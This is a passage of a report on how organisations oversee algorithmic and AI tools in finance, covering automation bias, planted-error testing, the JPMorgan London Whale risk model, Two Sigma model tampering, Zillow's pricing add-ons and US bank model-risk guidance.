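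The county later discovered that some database queries had been wrongly returning zero, so the tool had sometimes scored families as if they had no history of a particular problem. De-Arteaga and colleagues recalculated the scores and compared them with the ones workers had seen. Workers were less likely to follow the recommendation when the displayed score was wrong, even when overriding it required a supervisor's approval.

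The hotline workers had several things that the radiologists lacked. They had heard the call, which contained information the tool did not use, and could look up the family's records separately. *The State of AI Ethics Report (October 2020)* (2020) stresses this access in its summary of the study, because the correct history was still available in the records. The radiologists had only the image that the supposed AI had already interpreted. The hotline workers were also used to making these decisions, and the county did not expect them to follow the score every time. They may also have had more reason to think for themselves because real children were involved.

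The type of task may also have mattered. De-Arteaga and colleagues note that most evidence of automation bias comes from diagnosis, where there is a right answer to find. When people predict the future, they more often do the opposite and reject good advice after seeing it fail. Both the hotline score and the bond tool's ranking are predictions.

The workers may not have realised that a score was faulty. Someone who reads the records and forms their own view will disagree more often with a score that left those records out. Most of the wrong scores were close to the correct ones, and the researchers judged them against what the tool should have displayed, which could be a poor guide to what would happen to a child. The case still shows why an overseer needs a source of information other than the tool. In the bond fund, an analyst who reads only the tool's summary of a company's accounts will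 not find out if it omits half the debt.

### Rules that assume people can catch errors

Many laws and policies allow an organisation to use an algorithm as long as a person reviews its decisions. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) examines 41 such documents and argues that most of the evidence shows people cannot reliably provide the oversight they require. The policies also give everyone a false sense of security, which lets agencies adopt flawed tools, and they shift the blame for the tools' errors onto the front-line staff who were supposed to catch them.

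Adding a human reviewer could let more errors through if it leads a firm to accept a less accurate tool. Suppose a firm can choose between a tool that makes 10 errors in 1,000 decisions and a cheaper one that makes 20, and that a reviewer catches 30% of errors. If the firm accepts the cheaper tool because someone will be checking it, 14 errors will get through, compared with 10 if it had used the better tool with no reviewer.

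Green wants agencies to explain in writing why an algorithm suits the decision, and to provide evidence that the proposed oversight works. The public would have to review and approve this justification before the agency could use the tool. Adding a person would not make an untrustworthy algorithm acceptable.

The hotline study is one reply to Green, since it shows that people can sometimes oversee AI tools effectively. It is a single case against a large body of research, but it suggests that overseers fail partly because of how organisations set up their work. Sterz and colleagues list what an overseer needs: the power to intervene, enough knowledge to see the problem, control over their own actions, and the motivation to do the job properly. A rule could require these conditions, not just a person's presence.

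A reviewer who catches 30% of errors is better than none if the tool stays the same and the reviewer doesn't reject too many good recommendations. Green's concern is that a firm with a reviewer in place will choose a worse tool or test it less. The officials who approve an algorithm may also defer to it, but they have the advantage of being able to examine its record over thousands of cases. A front-line worker who sees one case at a time can't tell whether the tool is wrong 5% or 15% of the time.

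An investment firm that tells clients "a portfolio manager reviews every recommendation" relies on the same assumption as the policies Green criticises. The firm should be able to say what share of bad recommendations its managers catch.

### Remedies and the evidence for them

Asking people to judge a case before they see the tool's answer protects them from being steered by it. It should also help with errors of omission, since an analyst who has already listed the holdings that look risky won't be reassured when the tool flags nothing. But there is little evidence that it improves decisions. Sánchez describes forming a view first as part of good practice, but presents this as an untested idea. The German bankers who judged each loan before seeing the AI's rating stayed independent but were no more accurate than the AI. Judging first also takes as long as doing the work without a tool,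 so a firm could hardly require it for every decision.

Explanations are a popular remedy, but the evidence for them is weak. The fraud analysts who saw real explanations did no better than those who saw random facts. Sánchez adds that different methods can give contradictory explanations of the same prediction. Showing overseers something they can check is probably more useful. For example, if the bond tool reports that a company's debt has fallen, it should link to the page of the accounts that gives the figure.

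General training about AI is not enough either. In one randomised trial, 44 doctors who had completed a 20-hour course on AI used a language model to work through six cases. For half of the doctors, the researchers put serious errors into the model's advice on three cases, and these doctors reasoned less accurately than the others. Because every doctor had taken the course, we can't tell from the trial whether the course reduced the harm.

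A firm can directly measure how well its overseers catch AI errors by planting some. It could copy the design that Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues (2023) used in *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists*. They gave six radiologists invented AI results for 90 chest x-rays and made 12 of the results wrong, including both false alarms and missed findings. They also varied whether the radiologists thought the AI's results would be kept on record, which could affect how willing people are to disagree.

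Suppose a bond fund plants 20 faulty recommendations over several months and its analysts catch 12. The catch rate is 60%, although with so few cases the true rate could be anywhere from about 36% to 81%. If the analysts also found 6 real errors in that time, there were probably around 10 in total (6 / 0.6), so about four got through. This estimate works only if the planted errors are as hard to spot as the real ones. Planting errors may also keep analysts alert by making errors less rare, but too many may lead them to reject good advice. The firm must remove each planted error before anyone trades on it.

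Fewer and better-ranked alerts help a reviewer use limited time well, as the example with 108 alerts showed. But reviewers may stop examining anything without an alert. The breast-screening readers, for example, missed more of the cancers that the AI had not marked. The reviewer should therefore also get a few unflagged cases each week, without being told which ones they are. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite evidence that people show less automation bias when they have to answer to others for their decisions. A manager could ask an analyst to explain one accepted recommendation a week, as well as the rejected ones.

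Regular practice without the tool is the obvious remedy for lost skill. In a letter with the same title as the Polish study, Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) recommend scheduled periods with the AI turned off and separate checks of doctors' performance with and without it. They argue that doctors who search less for growths may be using their attention better elsewhere, and that this is harmful only if the hospital doesn't preserve the skills it needs when the AI fails.

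But the Polish doctors already had plenty of practice without AI, which was off for almost half of their colonoscopies after its introduction. Detection fell in those procedures. If the AI caused the fall, regular practice without it was not enough to prevent it. Measuring people's unaided performance and telling them their results might work better, because a doctor who knows their detection rate is being measured has a reason to search carefully. None of these studies tested this. The bond fund's analysts could rank 30 bonds without the tool every quarter, and the risk function could compare their results with earlier quarters.

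### Designing the overseer's job

These remedies require a lot of effort from people whose work may already be dull. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) held four workshops with 12 psychologists and computer scientists who had experience grading students' work. Each had 20 minutes to oversee an AI that had graded 82 answers, or about 15 seconds per answer. Most began by regrading every answer themselves, but soon found this impossible and frustrating. Some participants said they felt bored, tired or useless.

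Regrading everything is a good way to catch errors, but it removes the reason for using the AI. The participants thought it would have helped to know exactly what their job was, where the AI was strong or weak, and how their work made a difference, and to have contact with other people. One participant looked only for students the AI had unfairly failed, and had a better time than the others because the task had a clear purpose.

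The groups then designed screens on paper. All four sorted or grouped the answers so that overseers could concentrate on the important ones, such as borderline fails. Two groups left out the button for accepting each grade because it would have encouraged people to go through the answers one by one. One of these also added a place to share strange answers with colleagues. Some participants wanted the AI to look and talk like a colleague, which Faas and colleagues warn could make people trust it too much. The researchers turned the groups' ideas into 12 points for designers to consider, but did not test whether the screens helped anyone find more errors. For a bond fund, the easiest idea to adopt is giving each analyst a specific target, such as finding recommendations that ignore when a company's debt falls due.

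A screen designed with its users does not guarantee good oversight. Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI*, interviewed 10 doctors to design a screen for supervising a Google system that questions patients. The system was not allowed to give medical advice, so it wrote a note with a proposed diagnosis and treatment plan, which a supervising doctor could edit, approve or replace with a follow-up consultation. The researchers tested this on 60 invented cases played by actors. Early-career doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants wrote notes on the same cases, and the supervisors did not know who or what had written each one.

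The supervisors approved the AI's message to the patient, sometimes after editing it, in 93% of cases. Independent doctors judged that the supervisors' edits improved the AI's diagnosis in only about 4 of the 60 cases and made it worse in 13. The supervisors improved the early-career doctors' diagnoses in about 12 cases. They therefore helped more when the first draft was weaker, as is generally true of people working with AI.

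The result makes the supervisors look slightly worse than they were. They were good at correcting details the AI had invented, and many of their edits only shortened its long notes. They also couldn't ask the patient a quick question. The hotline workers had separate sources of information, but these doctors had only the AI's conversation with the patient.

Supervisors found reviewing a case tiring, and it took them about 60% of the time that doctors had needed for a full text consultation in an earlier study. That figure is a rough guide to how much review time a firm should set aside. If an analyst needs an hour to assess a bond alone, five minutes is probably too little to do much more than sign off on the tool's assessment.

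### How juniors learn to judge

Today's overseers mostly learned their jobs before the tools arrived. A junior credit analyst used to spend years reading accounts and writing first drafts, while a senior colleague pointed out mistakes. A language model can now write the draft in a minute. The people AI helps most are often those who would otherwise have learned by doing the work it takes over, which Sisodia (2026) calls the AI apprenticeship paradox in *Artificial Intelligence in Finance and the Early-Career Skills Shift*.

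The evidence on whether AI tools help people learn is mixed. Sisodia cites a study of customer support in which an AI assistant raised novices' productivity much more than that of experienced staff, perhaps by passing on the best workers' methods. But in an experiment with school mathematics, pupils with unrestricted access to a chatbot did better during practice and could do worse later without it. A version designed as a tutor avoided much of this harm.

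Endoscopy gives some reason for optimism. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) reports better later results for doctors who had trained with AI, although the study was retrospective and included only six doctors. In the Norwegian trial, the seven less experienced doctors found growths in 31.9% of patients before using AI, 39.5% with it and 36.3% afterwards. After adjustment for differences between patients, there was almost no lasting gain, but no loss either. However, looking for growths is a narrow task, and the doctors still did the whole examination themselves, whereas a junior analyst who only edits the tool's draft may never practise deciding what to look for in a company's accounts.

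Sisodia proposes that students do a task first without AI and then with it, look for errors planted in an AI's work, and defend their reasoning aloud. Later, they would apply what they learned to a new company. Nobody has yet shown that this sequence works better than ordinary training. A fund could try it cheaply by having each junior write one credit note each week before seeing the tool's version, then review the differences with a senior analyst.

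The harm from doing nothing would take years to appear. If a fund hires two juniors a year instead of six because the tool writes the drafts, and half of each intake leaves within five years, each intake will produce one experienced analyst instead of three. That analyst may also have spent those five years approving the tool's drafts. The fund could find out much earlier whether juniors are learning to catch mistakes by giving them the same planted-error test as their seniors every year.

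## When do practitioners' own interests distort the tool?

The people who know a trading tool best often have a financial stake in what it reports. A bond manager may spot a bad risk estimate sooner than anyone on the risk team, but a low estimate may also let the manager hold a larger position and earn a larger bonus. Other practitioners worry that a good tool will make them less valuable. Both groups can distort a tool through advice that sounds expert, and it may be hard to tell which advice is biased because some of it is right.

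Suppose a position is equally likely to make $4 million or lose $5 million. The manager receives 10% of any gain and pays nothing towards a loss. On average, the clients lose $500,000 before the bonus, while the manager gains $200,000. If a new model halves the estimated risk, the fund's limits may let the manager double the position, which doubles both averages. Real incentives are seldom this lopsided, because a bad year can cost managers their jobs and many have their own savings in the fund. But this manager would find it easy to believe the old model was too cautious.

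### The model that halved a bank's reported risk

At JPMorgan Chase, the largest American bank, the Chief Investment Office invested deposits the bank had not lent out. As Zeissler, Bennett and Metrick (2014) describe in *JPMorgan Chase London Whale Z*, the office also traded credit derivatives, contracts that work rather like insurance against companies' defaults. In December 2011, senior executives told it to shrink this portfolio while keeping trading costs low and preserving the chance of profiting from unexpected bankruptcies. The traders tried to do all this by buying some contracts and selling others, and by the end of March the portfolio had tripled from $51 billion to $157 billion. One trader's positions were so large that the press called him the London Whale.

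The bank limited the unit's risk with a measure called value at risk (VaR), which estimates the most that a portfolio is likely to lose over a set period. If the one-day VaR is $100 million at 95% confidence, losses should exceed $100 million on about one trading day in 20. In January 2012 the unit exceeded its VaR limit for four days in a row, and the bank as a whole exceeded its limit too.

A replacement model was nearly ready. The unit thought the existing model overstated its risk, and new international capital rules gave it another reason to want a change. Patrick Hagan, a mathematician in the unit, built the new model. The bank's internal task force reported in January 2013 that Hagan had never built a VaR model before and had asked for more support than he received.

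*JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades* (2013), the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' record of a hearing on the losses, includes emails about the approval among its exhibits. In one, an employee advised a colleague to "keep the pressure on our friends in Model Validation and QR", the groups that dealt with the bank's models. In another, the sender estimated that the new method would cut the unit's VaR from more than $115 million to about $76 million, and expected the limit problems to stop the following Monday. The unit switched to the new model on 30 January, and its reported VaR fell by about half.

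Treasury & Risk's *Spreadsheet Snags* (2013) reports the task force's finding that part of the fall in VaR came from a faulty spreadsheet formula. Hagan had meant to divide each change in a rate by the average of the old and new rates, but the spreadsheet divided it by their sum. If a rate rose from 2.0% to 2.2%, the correct result would be 0.2 / 2.1, or 9.5%, but the spreadsheet gave 0.2 / 4.2, or 4.8%. The market therefore looked half as volatile as it was. The task force could not establish how much of the fall came from this error.

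The bank's model review group noticed that staff were entering data into the spreadsheets by hand, which could cause mistakes, but it approved the model anyway. It also asked for only limited back-testing, which compares a model's estimates with what then happened.

Back-testing is good at catching errors of this size. If daily results follow a bell curve and a model reports half the correct 95% VaR, losses will exceed the reported figure on about 20% of days instead of 5%. Over 60 trading days, the chance of seven or more such losses is only about 3% with a correct model, but more than 97% with the faulty one. A reviewer with no experience trading credit derivatives could have run this test.

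The bank went back to the old model in May. By December the portfolio had lost $6.2 billion, and the following year the bank agreed to pay regulators $1.02 billion in penalties.

### Motive and blame

The unit was over its limit, its staff pressed for approval, and the new model contained errors. It is less clear whether anyone wanted the model because it would hide risk. Senate investigators accused the unit's staff of attacking risk measures and proposing changes that would lower them. Carrier Management (2013), a trade publication, reports that Hagan suggested by email how the bank could rearrange its risk modelling to accommodate the unit's rising figures. A member of the central modelling group then warned him by phone that there was "a bit of sensitivity around this topic". A spokeswoman for the bank acknowledged mistakes but said senior management had acted in good faith.

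The timing fits either view. An email about the risk figures for 9 January, before the run of breaches, shows that someone was already hoping the model would be approved, so the unit did not invent it to end the breaches. But a unit over its limit has strong reason to want a quick approval and little reason to ask why the new figure is so much lower.

A correct VaR might not have prevented the loss. Zeissler and colleagues report that the traders and their managers also disregarded several other risk measures that quarter. The unit's head stopped the trading only after the portfolio breached a limit on how much it would lose if credit spreads widened by 10%.

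The traders distorted the prices more directly than they distorted the risk model. As losses grew, they stopped valuing their positions as accounting rules required. Many firms use the midpoint between dealers' buying and selling prices, but these traders used whichever end of that range was better for them. The bank later reduced its reported revenue for the quarter by $660 million. Any tool trained on those valuations would have learned to value similar positions too favorably.

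Bonuses may not have been the only motive. In a message that the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations published, a trader wrote that "you don't lose 500M without consequences". People afraid to report a loss can distort a number as badly as people hoping to be paid for a gain. American prosecutors charged two other traders over the valuations but dropped the charges in 2017.

Banks gain the most from reporting low risk when they are short of capital, because regulators let them hold less capital if their reported risk is lower. *The Strategic Underreporting of Bank Risk* (Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng, 2017) compared banks' value-at-risk (VaR) figures with their later trading losses. After a bank's equity capital fell, its losses exceeded its reported VaR more often in the next quarter. The study covers whole banks, so it can't show whether traders, modellers or executives were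 responsible.

### How honest complaints can bias a tool

In April 2011, nine months before JPMorgan switched models, two of the bank's supervisors, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, warned about model users' motives in guidance on managing the risks of models. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) later adopted the same text as its *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*. The guidance treats users' questions as useful because they can make developers explain and justify their assumptions, but it also gives reasons not to rely on those questions.

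Users may say little if a model hardly affects their results, or if they think correcting it would be expensive or bad for business. When they do speak up, they tend to focus on what affects their measured performance or pay, and they are "less likely to challenge an outcome that results in an advantage for them". The guidance adds that users may think a model is safe merely because decisions based on it have turned out well. JPMorgan's credit portfolio, for example, had consistently made money until the end of 2011.

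One-sided complaints can bias a tool even when each complaint is correct. Suppose the bond tool makes 20 errors of equal size on a manager's holdings. Ten make a bond look too risky and ten make one look too safe, so the estimate for the whole portfolio is about right. The manager reports eight of the bonds that look too risky and two of those that look too safe, and the developers correct all ten. The tool now makes half as many errors, but eight of the remaining ten make a bond look too safe, so the portfolio as a whole appears safer than it is.

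The manager in this example told the developers nothing false, so checking each complaint would not reveal the problem. The developers should ask the manager to review a random sample of the tool's estimates, including those that make the portfolio look safe. After each batch of corrections, they can also check whether the estimated risk of the whole portfolio has changed. If nearly every correction lowers it, someone outside the desk should look for estimates that are too low.

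The guidance similarly tells banks to consider the motives behind users' suggestions and to seek criticism from people outside the business that uses the model. Regulators replaced the guidance in 2026, but bond managers still have the incentives it described.

### The modeller at Two Sigma

Developers can have the same conflict of interest, especially at quantitative funds, where a researcher's pay may depend on how much value a model's forecasts add. Two Sigma, a New York investment firm, uses such models to choose trades for clients. In January 2025 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) fined it $90 million. According to the SEC's order, employees had recognised by March 2019 that the firm's models were vulnerable to unauthorised changes, but the firm did not address this until August 2023. Two Sigma settled without admitting or denying the findings.

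The SEC later sued a Two Sigma researcher, Jian Wu, alleging that Wu secretly altered at least 14 models between November 2021 and August 2023 (*Quantitative Model Developer Charged with Defrauding Registered Investment Advisers*, 2025). Wu allegedly told the firm that the models produced unique forecasts when they largely copied those of its other models. The SEC puts the harm to some clients at $165 million or more, which Two Sigma repaid, and alleges that Wu received millions of dollars in extra pay.

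Prosecutors also brought criminal charges against Wu. Bloomberg Law's *Ex-Two Sigma Quant Tweaked Models to Boost His Pay, US Says* (2025) describes higher pay as his alleged goal. Prosecutors said in September 2025 that Wu was a fugitive, according to Foley's *Parallel SEC-Criminal Actions Have Not Gone Away* (2025). The claims against Wu are allegations, whereas the earlier order concerned the firm's controls.

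Copying even a good forecast can make a fund take more risk than it intends. Suppose a fund divides its money equally among ten models' forecasts. If one of those forecasts is secretly copied from another, a fifth of the money depends on a single forecast, while the fund's records show ten separate ones. If that forecast is wrong, the fund loses twice what it expected.

A firm can catch this without a trader by comparing its models' live forecasts every day and investigating any two that suddenly start to agree. It can also require a second person to approve each change to a model, and use a program that the modeller can't edit to check that the approved version is running. Colleagues may notice a problem first, but that helps only if they feel free to report it. The SEC also found that Two Sigma had required departing employees to state that they had not filed a complaint with any government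 agency.

### When a tool threatens pay or standing

Some practitioners want a tool to fail, or at least not to interfere with their work. Lending provides good evidence of how they can distort one. Berg, Puri and Rocholl (2013), in *Loan Officer Incentives and the Limits of Hard Information*, studied a bank that paid its loan officers according to how much they lent and approved loans using a score based only on factual information about the borrower. The officers had no discretion over the decision itself but could still influence it through the data they entered. When an application fell short of the cut-off, they often entered it again with different information until it passed. Loans that had taken more attempts were more likely to default, which suggests that the officers were manipulating the score and not just correcting mistakes.

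An asset manager could look for the same pattern. Suppose analysts estimate how much bondholders would recover after a default, the bond tool turns these estimates into risk scores, and the fund may buy only bonds that score below 50. Of the bonds the analysts have assessed, 100 score within a point of the cut-off, and 70 of those score below it. If a bond near the cut-off were equally likely to fall on either side, a split at least that favourable would occur about once in 25,000 times. This would be a reason to examine the analysts' estimates, but it wouldn't prove cheating, because there may be an innocent explanation, such as analysts taking more care over borderline bonds.

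Brayne and Christin (2021), in *Technologies of Crime Prediction*, found another kind of resistance in an American police department and a criminal court. Police officers and legal professionals resented predictive tools because they feared that they would lose their skills and that managers would watch them more closely. Some put off using the tools, and some obscured the data the tools relied on. Brayne and Christin conclude that the tools had moved people's discretion to places where it was harder to see.

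Practitioners may also mislead their employer about whether a tool works. In *Organizational Barriers to Technology Adoption* (2017), Atkin, Chaudhry and colleagues tested this among football makers in Pakistan. They gave randomly chosen firms a new cutting method that wasted less material, but after 15 months few were using it. Workers were typically paid by the piece, and the new method slowed them down at first. Some misinformed the owners about its value. The researchers then offered one cutter and one printer at some of these firms about a month's earnings for showing the owner that they could use the method, and adoption rose significantly.

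Football makers do very different work from bond analysts, but the experiment is unusually direct evidence that pay affects what skilled workers tell their employer about a tool. It also suggests that fixing the incentive can be cheap. An investment firm could promise analysts whose methods go into the tool that their bonuses won't fall for two years, or pay them when another desk uses those methods successfully.

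Withholding is harder to study because it leaves no record. The teaching consultants who joked about giving a chatbot their tricks took part anyway. There is little direct evidence of how often investment professionals keep useful knowledge from developers, but a firm can get a rough idea by comparing what analysts tell developers with the reasons they give when arguing for a trade. If an analyst regularly cites lawsuits at the investment committee but never mentioned them in the design workshops, the developers should ask why. The analyst may have withheld the information or simply not thought of it.

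Resistance can also be justified. Nurses at Duke ignored the hospital's early sepsis alert because most of its alarms were false, and the child-welfare workers in Pennsylvania were less likely to follow scores that had been miscalculated. If a firm dismisses every objection as self-interest, it will miss faults like these. It should check the claim as well as the motive. When a trader says the tool's prices are unrealistic, a few dealers' quotes can show whether that is true, even if the trader wants the tool scrapped.

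### Reviewers who also know the market

Independent checks on a tool can fail even when several people are responsible for them. At JPMorgan, the group that approved the VaR model was separate from the trading desk, and the investment unit had its own risk managers. But the bank's task force found that some of these risk managers did not feel independent enough to challenge the unit. A new chief risk officer was still learning the job while the traders were building their positions.

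Another group checked the traders' valuations and raised no objection. In its 2013 order against JPMorgan Chase, the SEC found that losses went undetected partly because this group was ineffective. The bank itself concluded in its *CIO Task Force Update* (2012) that scrutiny had not kept up as the portfolio grew more complex.

A separate department may not be enough because, under the FDIC guidance, reviewers need an incentive to find faults, the competence to recognise them, and enough influence to get them corrected. A risk manager who doesn't understand credit derivatives has to accept the trader's explanation or object without being able to say why. The British regulator's 2025 review of trading firms found the same problem among some compliance staff.

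At JPMorgan, useful doubts about the unit's valuations came from people who knew the market and gained nothing from those valuations. Several firms on the other side of the unit's trades disputed how much collateral the trades required, which depended on what the contracts were worth. These firms also had interests, but they were opposed to the unit's.

The bond fund could get a similar check by pairing someone from the risk team with a trader from another desk whose bonus doesn't depend on the tool. The trader would judge whether the prices and assumptions were believable, and the risk reviewer would design the tests and report the result. Traders who review each other's tools might go easy on one another, so the risk team should choose the trader and change the pairing regularly. A firm with only one desk could hire a retired trader for a few days.

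A good tester with no trading experience could have caught the formula that divided by a sum, or noticed that two models made the same forecasts. Market knowledge matters more for assumptions that ordinary tests don't cover, such as how quickly a fund could sell what it owns. In an April 2012 email, JPMorgan staff put the unit's position in one credit index at $82 billion, equal to 10 to 15 days of trading by the entire market. If the unit could account for a fifth of all trading without moving the price too far, it would have needed 50 to 75 trading days to get out. Even a correct one-day VaR is of little use for judging the risk of a position like that.

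Much earlier, in a January email, someone close to the portfolio had called the size of the positions "scary" and asked for instructions. The unit kept adding to the positions for another two months. A reviewer who knew the market well enough to understand that email and had the authority to stop the trades would have had time to act.

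## Which governance arrangements give practitioners real influence?

Practitioners can see that a tool is making expensive mistakes and still be unable to do anything about it. Former employees say this happened at Zillow, an American property website that used an algorithm to help it buy houses. Staff who knew the work noticed a problem and complained, but they had almost no power over the prices.

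### The add-on that Zillow's analysts could not change

In 2018 Zillow began buying, repairing and reselling houses. It originally based its offers on an algorithm and the judgement of specialist pricing analysts, according to the court's *Jaeger v Zillow Order Granting Class Certification Motion* (2024). In November 2021 it closed the business, disclosed a $300 million write-down and announced plans to lay off a quarter of its staff, according to KSL's *US Supreme Court won't hear Zillow's bid to escape investor class action*. Shareholders sued, arguing that the company had misled them. Their *Corrected Consolidated Class Action Complaint* (2022) draws on accounts from five former employees and on press investigations, including Parker and Putzier's *What Went Wrong With Zillow?* (2021) in the Wall Street Journal.

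According to the complaint, Zillow's offers in early 2021 were too low. House prices were rising faster than the company had forecast, so it made more money than expected on each house but bought too few. Under a plan called Project Ketchup, it began adding money to offers that the analysts had already finished working on. A former data scientist estimated that the add-ons eventually raised offers by 7 to 8% on average.

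One former analyst could change other figures in the pricing spreadsheet but not the add-on. The analyst was told by email not to be "alarmed" if the values changed, and remembered pricing one house at $800,000 and then seeing $75,000 added. About 10% of offers had an add-on at first, but by September 2021 about 90% did.

The analyst complained to a manager, who never followed up. Other analysts wrote to the machine-learning team, which was "completely adamant" that the add-on was correct. When the data scientist asked whether anyone was worried about overpaying, a supervisor replied that someone else was making the decisions and that the company was willing to take more risk. Zillow bought 1,800 houses in the first quarter of 2021, 3,805 in the second and 9,680 in the third.

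Zillow had told investors that it aimed to keep its gain or loss on houses within about 2%. On a $400,000 house, that is $8,000, while a 7% add-on costs $28,000. An offer with that add-on could work only if the house gained several per cent in value before Zillow sold it. For a while houses gained that much, and in the second quarter the company still made nearly 6% on each one. Judged by those results, the analysts would have seemed wrong about the add-ons.

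No trial has tested these allegations. In *Jaeger v. Zillow Group, Inc* (2022), a judge in the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington let most of the case proceed, but had to treat the allegations as true at that stage. Zillow denied fraud and agreed in October 2026 to pay $212.5 million to end the suit, according to Corso's *Zillow To Pay $212M To Exit Investors' Home-Flipping Suit* (2026). In its *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (2026), Zillow Group describes manual adjustments meant to make the algorithm more accurate, and says it closed the business because it couldn't predict prices well enough. Fortune (2022) reports that the algorithm itself was struggling in an overheated market, so it is unclear how much of the loss came from the add-ons.

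The analysts may not have been better forecasters either. The offers that were too low in early 2021 came from a process that included them. The former analyst later reviewed houses that had failed to sell and always found the add-on to blame, but that review left out any houses on which a high offer made money. The analyst also had a personal reason to object to the add-ons, which threatened a performance rating based on accurate valuations.

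Zillow could have tested its analysts' claims without first believing them. Outside valuers could have priced 100 of the houses within a few weeks, or the company could have left the add-on out of a random tenth of its offers. According to the former analyst, the people whose work drew the complaints were also the ones who answered them, and they had no obligation to test anything.

### The powers that matter and what they require

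Practitioners need a say in approving the tool's purpose, blocking its launch, demanding changes, and stopping its use, and they need a way to take objections above their own manager. According to the former analyst, Zillow's analysts had none of these powers over the add-on.

The purpose comes first because it determines what counts as an error. An analyst estimating a house's sale price will see an extra $75,000 as a mistake, but a manager trying to buy more houses may consider it worth paying. If the two have agreed on a written purpose, the analyst can at least show that someone has changed it. The power to block a launch should also cover later changes, since Zillow's add-on changed a process that was already running.

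When a trader demands a change, developers should either make it or refuse in writing, with a reason, by a fixed date. Complaints that go over a manager's head have to reach someone with a different goal from the manager's. At Zillow, they would have reached the executives who had set the buying targets, so in such a company the final appeal should go to the board's risk committee.

These powers are of little use without time, suitable pay, training and a record. Practitioners need hours set aside to examine the tool. If the firm scores them on accuracy, it should score the price they proposed, not the price after someone else changed it. Training should help them replace complaints that are easy to dismiss, such as "the add-on is ruining my prices," with claims others can check, such as "we are listing houses with add-ons above $50,000 for less than we paid."

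The record of practitioners' objections should include the evidence for each one, who answered it, what they decided and what happened afterwards. If practitioners made 40 objections in a year and developers rejected all of them, the practitioners may have been wrong every time, or the developers may have stopped listening. Someone outside both groups could investigate ten of the objections to find out which.

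### Who decides what about the bond tool

For the bond tool, the asset manager could divide the powers like this:

| Decision | Portfolio manager | Developer | Independent risk function | Senior executive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Proposes it | Says what the data can support | Checks that the firm can measure success | Approves it |
| Launch | Can block it | Supplies the test results | Can block it | Approves it if nobody has blocked it |
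| Changes | Can demand one | Makes it or refuses in writing | Tests any change that could affect trades | Settles disputes |
| Stopping | Can stop it for their own fund | Can stop it for a technical fault | Can stop it for every fund | Approves the restart, if the risk function agrees |
| Objections | Can go straight to the risk function | Can do the same | Keeps the record | Answers any that are overdue |

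The portfolio manager can block the tool but can't approve it alone, because a tool that understates risk may increase the manager's bonus. JPMorgan's new risk model could have done this for its traders. A manager might also block a good tool to protect their standing, so a block could expire after 30 days unless the risk function finds evidence to support it. A decision to stop the tool should take effect at once, because the fund can go back to choosing bonds without it while others investigate.

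Credit analysts and traders should be able to record objections themselves, because the manager who would otherwise pass on their complaints may also decide their pay.

Suppose the developers retrain the model, and the new ranking favours bonds that seldom trade. A trader objects that the desk can't buy them at the prices shown. The developers have five working days to respond, and refuse to change the model because its forecasts passed every test. The risk function then asks dealers for quotes on 20 of the highest-ranked bonds. If trading costs exceed the forecast gain on 14 of them, the risk function restores the old version until the developers include those costs in the new one. The executive gets involved only if the developers dispute the finding. The trader doesn't need to win an argument about modelling, because the risk function has a duty to check the claim and the power to act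 on the result.

### Effective challenge

American bank supervisors call this kind of review "effective challenge". The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) defines it as critical analysis by experts who understand the subject, are independent enough to remain objective, and have enough standing in the organisation to get a model changed.

Few people have all of these qualities. The portfolio manager understands bonds and has standing, but is not independent of the results. The developers know the model best, but would be reviewing their own work. Even a risk reviewer paired with a trader from another desk may find it hard to contradict a manager who earns ten times as much.

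Large financial firms usually separate three groups to keep reviewers independent. The business, which includes the portfolio manager and often the developers, uses the tool and is responsible for its results. The independent risk function challenges the business. Internal audit checks whether the other two are doing their jobs. Under the Federal Reserve's guidance, auditors would generally evaluate whether the bank manages its models rigorously and effectively, rather than validate the model again. For the bond tool, an auditor might pick ten objections from the record and check whether anyone tested them. If the developers had closed all ten themselves, that would be a serious fault, and the auditor could find it without knowing anything about bonds.

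This separation also has a drawback for practitioners. It places them on the business side, which others are supposed to check, so a firm could take it as a reason to exclude them from the review. The review would then lack the people most likely to notice an unrealistic price. Practitioners can supply evidence and choose difficult cases without having the final say on whether the tool passes.

### What American bank supervisors advise

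The Federal Reserve, the FDIC and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) jointly issued the guidance, known as SR 26-2, on 17 April 2026. It replaced the 2011 guidance, which had warned about the motives of people who use models. The agencies expect the new guidance to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

Under SR 26-2, model users can provide business context and practical insight while developers build a model, and the two groups may test it together. Business managers may question a model's methods or assumptions, particularly when its results surprise them. After launch, users' feedback can improve later versions. When a model relies heavily on practitioners' expert judgement, comparing its outputs with actual outcomes helps to show how good that judgement was.

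But SR 26-2 sets no enforceable standards, and supervisors won't criticise a bank merely for departing from it. They can still act if a bank manages its models so badly that it breaks the law or becomes unsafe. A trader at an American bank can therefore cite the guidance in an argument with developers, but can't use it to insist on being heard.

The guidance also treats the rigour of a validation as more important than the reviewers' place in the organisation. There is a good case for this, since a separate group at JPMorgan approved the faulty risk model. It also helps smaller banks, which may not be able to afford a separate department. But an outsider can see whom a reviewer reports to from an organisation chart, and has to read the review to judge its rigour. A bank that relies on rigour alone should keep enough evidence for someone else to check the review, including the objections that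 reviewers rejected.

SR 26-2's definition of a model leaves out simple arithmetic and fixed rules that have no statistical, economic or financial theory behind them, even though these can change a decision. Zillow was not a bank, but if a bank added a flat 7% to every price its model produced, the addition might fall outside the definition and still affect decisions more than anything the definition covers. Practitioners should therefore have a say over the final number used in the decision, including anything added after the model has run.

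A footnote excludes generative AI and AI agents because both are new and changing quickly. If a bank owned the bond tool, SR 26-2 would cover the statistical model that ranks the bonds but not the language model that explains the ranking. The bank would have to decide for itself how to control the explanations. *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, an opinion article in American Banker, predicted that bank examiners would still ask about effective challenge for these systems.

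### The examiner framework of November 2026

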